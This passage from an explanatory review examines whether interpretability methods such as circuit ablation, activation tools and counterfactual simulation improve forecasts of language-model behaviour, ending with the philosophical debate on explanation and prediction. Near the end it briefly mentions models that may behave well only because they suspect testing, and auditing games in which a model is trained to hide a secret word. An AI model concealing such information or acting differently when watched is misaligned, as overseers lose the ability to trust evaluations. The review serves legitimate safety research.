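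One misranked pair consists of Wang and colleagues' name circuit, which has 963 connections in this study, and a circuit of the same size found by EAP-IG. The researchers ran each circuit three times on each of 100 test sentences, with replacement signals from a different sentence each time. Based on the published percentages, the name circuit gave the network's answer in 297 of the 300 runs, and the EAP-IG circuit did so in 288. But the EAP-IG circuit's output probabilities were closer to the network's on average, so a researcher choosing by faithfulness would have picked the circuit that disagreed with the network more often.

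The two scores can differ even without any distortion, because divergence depends on all the probabilities and agreement depends only on which answer is most probable. A circuit may track the probabilities closely on most sentences and still rank the wrong name first on a few.

To test whether the replacement signals contributed to the misranking, Geng and colleagues restored the signals that some of the ablated connections carry in the intact network. For the pair above, restoring about a fifth of the groups of ablated connections was enough to reverse the ranking. They repeated this for 100 misranked pairs and reversed the ranking in 96. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough, and these were typically the ablated inputs to a single component.

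These reversals show that the ranking depends on the replacement signals. They are weaker evidence that the intact signals themselves correct the ranking, because the researchers tried up to 50 restorations per pair and did not compare them with other changes of the same size. The agreement score also comes from runs with ablation, which is unavoidable because a circuit can't run without some value for the missing signals.

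Geng and colleagues tested how often misranking occurs by swapping some components of four published circuits for others and comparing the resulting variants in pairs. In one of the four tasks, GPT-2 small must supply the letters of an acronym. For the greater-than task, they counted valid years instead of agreement with the network.

| Task | Misranked, resample ablation | Misranked, mean ablation | Misranked, zero ablation |
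|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

Resample ablation has an advantage in this comparison because the agreement score always uses it too. When it misranked circuits, the median loss was only one percentage point of agreement. Under zero ablation the losses could be large. In the misranked greater-than pairs, the circuit with the better faithfulness score gave valid years 26 percentage points less often than the other.

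Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that a circuit's faithfulness depends on the ablation method. The table shows that the ranking of circuits by faithfulness also depends on the method. Among circuits that four automated search methods found for these tasks, faithfulness misranked 13 to 24% of pairs even under resample ablation, and scoring by logit difference did about as badly. A search guided by faithfulness can therefore discard the circuit that would have given better forecasts.

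### Different explanations can pass the same tests

Thousands of different explanations of the same network can all get a perfect score. In one XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, Méloux and colleagues tested every subgraph and found 85 circuits that computed XOR without error. They then searched for ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activity. They found 45,543 labelings, an average of about 536 per circuit.

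The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry it out. One candidate algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks separately for the input pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1). They tested each match by replacing the neurons' values with those from another input and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm implied. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways in total to match them to the network's neurons.

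This freedom arises because a researcher who reads a neuron as a logic gate has to decide which activity levels count as "on". In a similar network, one neuron's activity is lowest when exactly one input is 1, higher when both are 0, and highest when both are 1. If the upper two levels count as on, the neuron computes whether the inputs are equal. If only the highest does, it computes whether both are 1. Both readings fit everything the neuron does on XOR's four inputs, but if an unfamiliar input brought it to the middle level, it would be on under the first reading and off under the second.

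Méloux and colleagues didn't test their rival explanations on new inputs, where rival explanations can lead to different predictions. In the name task, for example, the three-step rule and the subject rule led to different predictions when both names were repeated.

Larger networks had more explanations. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of labelings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. But training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations. A language model performs far more tasks, so it may have fewer competing explanations than its size suggests.

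*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) proves that one can approximate any transformer by deleting parts of a larger random one. This implies that studying components in isolation may reveal little about what the whole network does.

Comparisons between networks are uncertain for a similar reason. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict steps in short logical proofs, then compared the circuits of an ordinary network and one with 75% of its weights set to zero. The two lists of top ten attention heads overlapped heavily when a fixed rule broke ties between equally scored heads, but much less with random tie-breaking. Someone who saw only the first result might expect findings about one network to hold for the other.

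Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations may be harmless if they all predict the behavior. For forecasting, this defense applies only to inputs on which researchers have compared the explanations.

### One circuit can combine several mechanisms

Automated searches usually return one circuit per dataset, choosing connections by their average score over all inputs. If half the inputs depend on one set of connections and half on another, the circuit can include both sets.

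Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, deliberately produced this situation by mixing two tasks in equal parts and searching for a single circuit in Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters. One task was addition, as in "10 + 50 =". The other was to read which object is in which box and then complete a sentence such as "Box D contains the". Each circuit in the table has 5% of the model's connections.

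| Inputs used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition circuit and the box circuit each fail on the other task's inputs, so the model evidently handles the two tasks differently. Yet the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 15% appear only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 28% in both. A researcher who saw only the mixed circuit's scores would have no reason to suspect that it contained two mechanisms.

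A circuit can also fail on other versions of the same task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the complexity or the kind of content, and found a circuit for each variant in up to three models. They then tested each circuit on the other variants of its task. In 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, each circuit worked about as well on the other variant as that variant's own circuit did. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did. In the model Qwen2.5, for example, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

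Only the seven pairs that failed in both directions are strong evidence of separate mechanisms. When a circuit works in only one direction, one variant may need a larger version of the mechanism that the other uses. Counting shared connections would not have shown which pairs have separate mechanisms, because the median overlap was similar, at 45% for pairs that failed in both directions and 54% for pairs that worked in both.

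Rai and colleagues propose sorting the inputs into groups with similar connection scores before the search, then finding a circuit for each group. In all seven clear cases, sorting mostly put the two variants in different groups. In four of them, each variant also had circuits that clearly suited only that variant. Random grouping produced a similar division in two of the seven. For the remaining pairs of variants, sorting did not consistently do better than random grouping.

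This method is of limited use for forecasting so far. Researchers get the connection scores by running the model, so they can't use them to predict which circuit the model will apply to a new input. Rai and colleagues list the assignment of new inputs to groups as an open problem.

### Simplifications that fail on new inputs

Researchers often simplify a component's activity before describing what the component does, for example by keeping only the few directions in which the activity varies most. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a network simplified this way still behaves like the original on new inputs.

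Small transformers trained on sequences of 20 types of brackets, nested up to ten deep, had to choose the closing bracket that matched an earlier opening one. They became perfect on patterns of opening and closing seen in training, nearly perfect on new patterns, and about 75% accurate on nesting deeper than in training. The first layer seems to compute the nesting depth at each position, and an attention head in the second layer uses this to find the most recent unmatched bracket.

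Friedman and colleagues simplified the queries and keys that determine where an attention head attends. The networks represent each token with 32 dimensions, but four were enough to reproduce nearly 100% of the original answers on familiar patterns. On new patterns, the simplified networks often gave different answers, although the originals were still almost always right. Someone relying on the simplified version would have predicted many errors that the original network did not make.

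The researchers used 1,000 training sequences to choose which dimensions to keep, so a direction that matters little on those sequences is likely to be lost. Suppose the right bracket beats its closest rival by 5 points of attention score on familiar patterns, and the discarded directions supply 1 of those points. Without them, the head still finds the right bracket on those patterns, but on a new pattern where the lead is only 0.5, losing 1 point would make it choose the rival. The doubled frequencies in the addition networks were easy to overlook for a similar reason.

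Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. The researchers made the head attend only to the highest-scoring bracket, a change that doesn't depend on any data. The simplified networks matched the originals closely except on deeper nesting, where they were slightly more accurate. Some of the original networks' errors must therefore come from attention spread over several brackets. The algorithmic description "find the most recent unmatched bracket" also omits this spread of attention, and it predicts perfect accuracy at any depth.

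Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger networks they had trained to predict the next character of Java code. The simplified versions matched the networks less closely on other programming languages than on Java. The gaps tended to be larger where the network had to use one particular feature precisely, and smaller where several nearby clues suggested the same character. If this holds more widely, simplification is riskiest for the algorithm-like behavior that circuit researchers most like to study.

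### What a stability certificate guarantees

A circuit can also change when researchers replace a few of the examples they used to find it. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting this by running an existing search method many times, each time on a random selection of the examples, and recording how often each component appears in the circuit. The method certifies components that are nearly always in or nearly always out, and leaves the rest out of the final circuit as undecided.

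For the name task, each run started with 100 sentences and deleted each one with a probability of 95%, leaving about five. To be certified, a component had to be in the circuit (or out of it) in more than 90% of runs. Suppose someone changes nine of the 100 sentences. The chance that a run deletes all nine is 0.95⁹, or about 63%, and in those runs the change makes no difference. At worst, the change could reverse the component's result in the other 37% of runs, which would still leave the original result with a majority of about 53%.

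In general, if p is the probability of deletion and τ the required share of votes, the certificate covers r changes, where r is the largest whole number for which

pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ

Anani and colleagues describe the certified circuit as unchanged by up to r additions, removals or substitutions, with 99.9% confidence. But they prove only that each certified component keeps its majority of the votes. Its share could still fall below τ, and the method would then label it undecided.

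The certificate does not show whether the circuit matches the network, since a search method that returned the same arbitrary circuit for every dataset would easily qualify for it. It also covers only nine changes in the name task and one for circuits in image classifiers, but a new kind of input may differ from every example in the dataset.

Anani and colleagues tested certified circuits on new kinds of input, where they usually did better than uncertified ones. But the researchers scored the circuits on whether they gave the correct answer, which may not be the network's answer. On a set of photographs chosen to fool image classifiers, the full network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%, so the circuits and the network can have agreed on at most 13% of the photographs. On a harder version of the name task with new distracting clauses, the certified circuit's accuracy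 was further from the network's than the uncertified circuit's was: GPT-2 small scored 79%, the uncertified circuit 85% and the certified one 91%.

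## Experiments on whether looking inside a model improves forecasts

Researchers identified most of the circuits discussed so far while trying to explain a behavior, and tested forecasts only afterwards. Four other studies explicitly tested forecasts. Information from inside the networks improved the forecasts in three of them, though in one of the three a simpler method sometimes did better. It made no difference in the fourth.

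### Measuring what an explanation adds

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested the explanations that language models give for their own answers. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" Counterfactual simulatability is the extent to which readers can use an explanation to infer the model's answers to related inputs.

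Predictions based on explanations that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave were right only about 80% of the time on questions with two possible answers. For example, GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich might be hard to find in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork, but then denied that pork belly would be hard to find. Explanations that people found more plausible did not lead to more accurate predictions.

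The explanation utility measure of Barez and colleagues is meant to capture how much explanations add, which a score of 80% alone doesn't show. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore has a predictor forecast each answer before and after seeing the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) does the same with human users and language models as predictors. By the same logic, a forecaster who can look inside a network should do better than one who can only observe it from outside.

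### Attention patterns that forecast a rule

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules fit the training data. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point when the string is read from left to right.

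Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so a network could get perfect accuracy by following either rule. The researchers tested the networks on 1,000 out-of-distribution strings that satisfy only the counting rule, such as "))((". A network that follows the counting rule labels all of these true, and one that follows the nesting rule labels them all false.

The networks all labeled familiar strings almost perfectly, but their labels for the new ones differed widely. Sixty-six networks labeled every new string true, while about 10% labeled at least 90% of them false. Another 18 used only the first bracket, a shortcut that would have failed on many of the training strings.

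Li and colleagues forecast which rule a network would follow by examining its attention heads on familiar strings only. They call a position a violation if the closing brackets up to that point outnumber the opening ones, as at the third bracket in "())(". A head counts as hierarchical if, at the end of the string, its attention separates violations from other positions in at least 80% of the strings that contain both. The counting rule doesn't depend on this distinction, so a hierarchical head suggests that the network has learned the nesting rule.

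Of the two- and three-layer networks that had such a head, 96% followed the nesting rule, defined as labeling more than half of the new strings false. Of the networks that followed the rule, 68% had such a head. The 96% overstates how well the heads predict behavior, because most two-layer networks leaned toward the nesting rule anyway.

Li and colleagues therefore compared the heads with a baseline that ignores the network's internals and uses only its number of layers, number of heads and weight decay (a training penalty on large parameters). They scored each method on networks not used to fit it. The score is AUROC, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen network that follows the nesting rule higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5.

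| Forecast from | Random split of networks | Networks with unseen settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the networks were split at random, some of those used for fitting had the same settings as those in the test, and forecasts from the settings alone were better than forecasts from the internals. The internals gave better forecasts only for combinations of depth and weight decay that the forecaster had not seen. Developers rarely train many copies of a large model with identical settings, so the test on unseen combinations is closer to most practical cases.

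A second experiment, by Li and colleagues, removed the rival baseline. It studied 79 language models that turn statements into questions and differ essentially only in their random starting values and the order of their training data. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model should move "does" to the front, but a model that has learned to move the first auxiliary verb will move "doesn't". In the training sentences, the first auxiliary was always the right one to move. Some models had an attention head that attended mainly to the right auxiliary in familiar sentences. Whether a model had such a head predicted which auxiliary it would move in new sentences, with an AUROC of 0.76.

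### A sign of the rule that isn't its cause

Li and colleagues tested whether the hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule. They made every head in the bracket networks attend equally to all earlier positions, which removes any information in the attention pattern.

The effect of ablation depended on the type of head. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations. In networks with these heads, ablation made the answers on new strings follow the nesting rule less, as expected. Sign-matching heads attend to violations only when the last bracket is a violation, and otherwise attend to the other positions. In networks with these heads, ablation made the answers follow the rule more. The presence of sign-matching heads therefore indicated that a network followed the rule, even though their attention interfered with it.

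This reversal appears when the researchers classify heads by their behavior on the new strings. When heads are classified by their behavior on familiar strings, as a forecaster would have to do, ablating either type tends to weaken the nesting rule. About a quarter of the heads that match signs on familiar strings switch to attending to violations on the new ones. The experiment therefore shows that a pattern can accompany a rule while working against it, but not that the heads used for the forecasts generally do so. In the question models, ablating the heads that attend to the right auxiliary changed the answers by less than one percentage point on average.

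Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads may be side effects of learning the nesting rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. In either case, the heads could still be useful for forecasting. They call their aim instrumentalist, meaning that they value an interpretation for the forecasts it allows, whether or not it describes the real mechanism. Similarly, geneticists can link red hair to a different response to painkillers without assuming that hair color affects pain.

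In their ablations, removing the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on the new ones, and the two effects had a correlation of just 0.24. Researchers usually test circuits only in-distribution, which here would have revealed little about which heads matter out-of-distribution.

### Causal features and wrong answers

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, reached a more favorable conclusion about causal mechanisms. They tried to tell whether answers from the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3 were right or wrong. The five tasks were choosing the name that isn't repeated, judging whether a price lies in a given range, naming a city's country, answering multiple-choice questions, and following an instruction to feign ignorance of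 Harry Potter.

For each task, the researchers took the key variable from a published algorithmic description. In the name task, this variable is whether the unrepeated name came first or second. To find where the residual stream carries the variable, they looked for directions that, when copied from one run into another, change the answer as the description implies. They used only ordinary prompts that the model had answered correctly.

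Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, copies this variable from a new prompt into runs on prompts the model is known to get right. Suppose the unrepeated name comes first in the new prompt, and one of the known prompts mentions Ann and then Bob. Copying the variable should make the model answer "Ann". If the model reliably gives the expected answer across many known prompts, it probably computed the variable correctly on the new prompt, and the method rates its answer to that prompt as likely to be right.

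The researchers then changed the prompts in ways that should not matter. Writing the names in Chinese, for example, reduced accuracy from 98% to 83%. Each test set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so always forecasting success would have scored no better than chance. One baseline was the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to its own answer. Others were classifiers trained on internal features chosen without regard to their causal role. The table gives the AUROC for six of the ten changes, using the best version of each method.

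| Task and change | Confidence | Non-causal features | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names: written in Chinese | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Prices: different currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Countries: prompt in another language | 0.908 | 0.812 | 0.939 |
| Countries: different examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple choice: misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.698 | 0.810 |
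| Harry Potter: reworded request | 0.739 | 0.660 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes and raised the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier baselines. The gains were large for names and prices, where researchers know the mechanism well, but small for the multiple-choice questions, where the description covers only how the model selects an option, not how it works out the answer. On unaltered multiple-choice questions, confidence did slightly better, at 0.810 against 0.785.

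Part of the advantage comes from the simulation rather than the choice of features. Huang and colleagues also trained the same kind of simple classifier on causal and non-causal features. For the multiple-choice and Harry Potter tasks, the causal feature was at the last token of the prompt, a position also used as a non-causal baseline, so the scores were nearly identical. Among the six changes to the other tasks, the causal features did better on five and worse on reworded name prompts, where they scored 0.665 against 0.749.

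Huang and colleagues found features in early layers that strongly affect a model's answer but are little help in predicting whether it will be right. They suggest that the model computes these features easily on every prompt, including those it answers incorrectly.

Counterfactual simulation doesn't strictly forecast, because the researchers have to run the model on the new prompt and then many more times with the copied variable. It can help a user decide whether to trust an answer the model has already given. A short program could check the answer to the name task directly, so the method would be useful in practice only on tasks where the right answer is harder to establish.

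### How a language model knows when to break a line

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) made a forecast from a mechanism before running the model on the relevant input. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, continues text whose lines have a maximum width. The model receives only a sequence of tokens, so it can't see when a line is full and has to work out how many characters the tokens take up.

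In one example, lines can hold at most 50 characters. The last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. Adding a space and the next word, "aluminum", would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line first. It gives the line break a probability of 0.79. If the element is tin, the word fits and the model continues the line.

The model first estimates how many characters the current line contains. Each attention head in the first layer attends to the last line break until the line reaches a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens, so where it attends indicates roughly how many tokens the line has. In effect, the head multiplies this number by the average token length, about four characters, and corrects the result if the recent tokens are longer or shorter than average. Different heads switch at different distances,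 so together they give a better estimate than any one of them, and heads in the second layer refine that estimate.

The model stores the count as a position on a curve rather than as the size of a single number. As the count rises from 1 to 150, the curve winds through about six dimensions of the residual stream, which keeps neighboring counts distinguishable without requiring very large values. At each line break, the model also stores the length of the line that just ended, which indicates the maximum width.

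Boundary heads then compare the current count, carried by the query, with the earlier line's length, carried by the key. Each head's parameters rotate one curve relative to the other so that a count matches a slightly greater length. The head therefore attends strongly to the earlier line break when the current line is almost full, whatever the line width. A single head's attention doesn't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets can together determine how many are left.

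Finally, the model combines the remaining space with the length of the predicted next word. It represents these two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. A classifier using this boundary identified line breaks in real text with an AUROC of 0.91.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the account with interventions. When they replaced the model's internal count with the average representation of another count, the model's likelihood of breaking the line changed accordingly. Ablating the dimensions that hold the count seriously impaired the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. After finding one boundary head, the researchers correctly predicted that there must be others, because a single head could not produce the curved representation they had observed.

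### An input designed to make the model miscount

To find an input that would mislead the model, Gurnee and colleagues examined what the counting heads do in a wider range of text. Some heads normally attend from one line break to the previous one, but in files that list changes to computer code, they sometimes attended to "@@", which marks the start of a group of changes. Counting from a point other than the last line break can make sense in such files.

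This suggested that "@@" might also divert the heads in ordinary prose, where it has no such meaning, and so disrupt the prediction of line breaks. The researchers inserted it into the aluminum example without changing the length of the line. The heads then attended to both "@@" and the line break, which disrupted the model's prediction of a new line. The researchers call this a visual illusion, by analogy with drawings in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter than it is. The symbol also disrupted the model's answers when they asked it directly to compare the lengths of two pieces of text.

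Any odd insertion might have confused the model, so Gurnee and colleagues tried 180 pairs of characters in the same places. Most had a moderate effect, and a new line remained the most probable continuation. A few had a large effect, and most of these, such as ">>" and "}}", seemed related to code or to marking boundaries in text. Pairs that diverted the heads more also tended to disrupt the line break more, which supports the proposed cause.

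This is the clearest success so far in forecasting from a mechanism. The researchers correctly predicted both the output and the internal change that would produce it. But they did not predict how far the probability would fall, and they found the other disruptive pairs by trying them. They also did not compare their forecast with guesses by people who had no access to the model's internals. Such a person would have had some success by guessing that symbols from code would confuse the model.

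The researchers who discovered the name circuit had also used it to find sentences that raised GPT-2 small's error rate, but they had described its heads only on sentences from their templates. Gurnee and colleagues had seen how the counting heads respond to "@@" before they inserted the symbol into prose, so they had to assume only that the heads would respond the same way in a new context. Their account gives little basis for forecasting behavior in situations they had not studied, such as documents whose line width changes.

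### Tools that describe a model's activity

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether general-purpose tools improve forecasts across many kinds of behavior in *Would this change your answer?* They built CHIVE, an automated system that searches a model's responses, mostly to real users' requests, for unexpected behavior. An AI agent then makes different edits to the prompt and measures how often the behavior still occurs.

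In one case, the model Gemma 3 misread a function that takes two arguments, "max" and "min", and adds "min" to a random whole number from 0 to "max" minus 1. With arguments of 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the arguments "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names evidently caused it.

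Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The false claims came from edits the investigating agent had thought worth trying, so they were not obviously wrong.

A second agent, Claude Opus 4.8, estimated the probability that each claim was true. In the baseline condition it read only the original conversation and the claim. In the other conditions it could also make up to five requests to one of three tools, each of which reads activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text:

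- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary sentences.
- A sparse autoencoder lists the features active at a token, each with a short label.

None of the tools improved the forecasts. The main evaluation used 1,294 claims about Gemma, roughly half of them true. Across different numbers of requests and tokens, the tools changed the AUROC by −0.012 to +0.004, and no change was statistically distinguishable from zero. The results were similar for a second model, Qwen3, and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the forecasts. Having another AI model revise the instructions for using the tools overnight to try to improve them did not help either.

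The agent made some use of the tools. In the misread-code case, one tool reported that Gemma was probably thinking of a random integer "between min and max", which pointed the agent to the right cause. In other cases the tools misled the agent or missed what mattered. Their outputs usually mentioned the edited feature of the prompt and the behavior, both of which the agent could already see in the conversation, but hardly ever connected the two. The natural-language autoencoder explicitly stated a cause for only 0.6% of the claims whose edit changed the behavior.

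### How far the negative result reaches

All three tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested describe activations, so the study did not test any circuits. The researchers think activations may not be enough, and that finding causes may require access to a model's parameters or circuits. It is also possible that the activations contain the relevant information but current tools fail to extract it, in which case better tools could still succeed.

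The agents also could not intervene on the model, because editing the prompt would have revealed the answer and changing the activations would have nearly revealed it. This ruled out patching, which most circuit research depends on. It also means nobody knows how good the forecasts could have been, since the effects of some edits may be impossible to predict without running the model.

Karvonen and colleagues describe the test as a stand-in for harder questions, because anyone who can run the model can try the edit and see the result. Developers most need these tools when they can't check an answer this way, for example when they want to know whether a model behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested. The researchers note that the behaviors they studied are mostly simple, and that more sophisticated behavior might have clearer internal representations. They still consider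 the result a bad sign and advise treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive.

The same tools have helped in auditing games, in which researchers train an unusual behavior into a model and an agent tries to uncover it. For example, an agent can find a secret word that a model was trained to hide by looking for concepts that are active inside the model but absent from the conversation. In CHIVE, the causes are ordinary features of the prompt, so they don't stand out in this way.

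Some researchers think these tools are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses, which CHIVE doesn't measure. Karvonen and colleagues therefore examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behavior. They gave older models a description of each behavior without its cause. In at least 60% of attempts, the models named the published cause among their first three guesses.

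Training on the results of CHIVE's experiments improved forecasts. Qwen3 became much better at judging whether an edit would change its own behavior, and was nearly as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations. But Llama 3.1, trained on the same data about Qwen3, forecast Qwen3's behavior equally well. The improvement therefore seems to come from examples of Qwen3's behavior rather than from special access to its internal state.

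### What separates the successes from the failure

In the three successful studies, the forecasters had a reason to connect something inside the network with a particular outcome. Li and colleagues reasoned that a violation-tracking head would accompany the nesting rule. Huang and colleagues had used interventions to find the variable the answer depends on, and Gurnee and colleagues knew which heads the line count depended on and what could divert them. The agents in CHIVE received descriptions of what the model was representing but had to work out whether it mattered. The connection need not be causal, as the sign-matching heads show, but the forecaster has to know that it exists.

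The successful studies also covered a few narrow tasks that the researchers understood in advance. CHIVE covers hundreds of unrelated behaviors, so nobody could have prepared an explanation of each one.

Different baselines may explain some of the contrast. CHIVE compared its tools with a capable language model that could read the whole conversation, while Huang and colleagues compared theirs mainly with Llama's own confidence and with classifiers trained on its activations. A stronger model that only read the prompts and answers might have recognized many of the errors, leaving less for the causal features to add. In the bracket experiment, a good source of outside information beat the internals whenever it was available.

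Researchers could directly test whether circuit explanations improve forecasts by giving CHIVE's agents one for each behavior. This would require explanations of behaviors that researchers had not chosen for their simplicity. Gurnee and colleagues needed a long investigation to explain line breaking alone, and they say their geometric approach takes a lot of researchers' time and is hard to apply to concepts less orderly than a count.

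## The philosophical argument over explanation without prediction

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) argued in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* that an event can be fully explained only if someone who knew the same things could have predicted it. Philosophers of science have debated this claim ever since.

### Explanation as derivation

If someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury drops briefly and then rises. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and leaves more room for the mercury. Then the mercury warms and expands more than the glass.

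Hempel and Oppenheim divide this explanation into two kinds of statement. Some describe the conditions, such as the glass tube, the mercury in it and the hot water. Others are general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. Together they logically imply that the mercury will drop and then rise. In general, an explanation has the form

C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ (conditions)
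L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ (laws)
therefore E (the event)

E must follow logically from the statements above it, and the derivation must need at least one of the laws. The statements must also be testable and true. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model, after "nomos", the Greek word for law.

The symmetry thesis follows almost immediately, because the logic of a derivation doesn't depend on when someone carries it out. The derivation that explains the mercury's drop after someone has seen it could also have predicted the drop, if that person had known the conditions and laws beforehand. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that an explanation is not fully adequate unless it could have served as a basis for predicting the event. Many everyday explanations don't meet this standard. People may say that a car turned over because a tire blew out at high speed, but nobody could have predicted the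 accident from the blowout and the speed alone.

In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel split the thesis into the claim that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction and the claim that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. He defended the first and left the second open.

### Predictions that explain nothing

The standard counterexample to the claim about predictions is a barometer. If it is a law that a storm follows whenever the reading on a working barometer drops sharply, anyone who sees such a drop can deduce that a storm is coming. But the drop doesn't explain the storm, since changes in the atmosphere cause both. In *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, a history of the debate, Salmon adds the case of sailors before Newton, who could predict the tides from the position and phase of the moon but had no idea why the two were related.

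Hempel considered a similar medical case. Koplik spots, which are small white spots inside the cheeks, appear early in measles and let a doctor predict the fever, but they don't explain it. Hempel replied that "measles always follows Koplik spots" may not be a true law, because injecting a little of the virus into the cheek might produce the spots without the disease. The prediction would then rest on a reliable rule of thumb rather than a law, so it would rightly not count as an explanation under his model.

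That reply doesn't work for another example Salmon discusses, which comes from the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger. One can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the position of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines, and the deduction explains the length. One can equally well deduce the pole's height from the length of the shadow. Both deductions use the same law, so nobody can dismiss it as a rule of thumb, yet the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall.

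A few philosophers continue to defend both claims. *A Critical Analysis of the Thesis of the Symmetry Between Explanation and Prediction* (1980), a doctoral dissertation, argues that the barometer is not a counterexample if we properly understand how much laws about indicators can explain. Most others accept that prediction is not enough for explanation. The harder dispute is whether explanation requires the ability to predict.

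### Survival and disease

In 1959 the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that evolutionary theory explains what has happened without being able to predict it. Leconte's *The predictive capacity of biological theories* summarizes the argument: fitness is a relation between an organism and its environment, and biologists can't foresee how the environment will change, so they can't predict which organisms will survive. After the change, they can often identify the trait that determined which ones survived.

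Suppose a flood covers the low ground of an island and kills every ground-nesting bird, while the birds that nest in trees survive. A biologist can explain the survival by where the birds nested. A year earlier, the same biologist might have known where the birds nested but had no reason to expect a flood. A drought or a new tree-climbing predator could have produced a different result.

The biologist Ernst Mayr agreed with Scriven in 1961. He wrote that nobody looking at the reptiles of the Permian period would have predicted that most of the flourishing groups would die out and that an undistinguished branch would give rise to the mammals.

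Scriven's other example was paresis, a disease that develops only in people who have had untreated syphilis for a long time. The untreated syphilis explains why a patient has paresis. But by Salmon's figure, only about 25% of people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, so a doctor who knew about the syphilis would have predicted that the patient would not get it.

Scriven restated the general point ten years later in *Explanation in the Biological Sciences*. He notes that radiation sometimes produces a mutation that the organism survives, though this is unlikely on any given occasion. An investigator can sometimes still establish afterwards that radiation was the cause. For Scriven, a prediction needs only a reliable correlation, while an explanation has to identify something in the past that has a special connection to what happened, such as a causal one.

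### Hempel's reply

Hempel denied that syphilis alone explains paresis. Syphilis is necessary for paresis, but a necessary condition does not in general explain an event. Only people with a ticket can win the Irish sweepstakes, but buying a ticket does not explain why a particular person won. Hempel held that any acceptable answer to "Why did this happen?" must show that the event was to be expected, with certainty or at least with reasonable probability.

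The explanation of paresis must therefore be missing something, and Hempel used skin cancer to show what it might be. Strong ultraviolet radiation causes skin cancer in some people but not most. Suppose some people are sensitive to radiation, and sensitive people develop cancer when exposed to enough of it. If a patient was exposed and developed cancer, a doctor can infer that the patient was sensitive. Exposure and sensitivity together imply the cancer, so anyone who had known both facts in advance could have predicted it.

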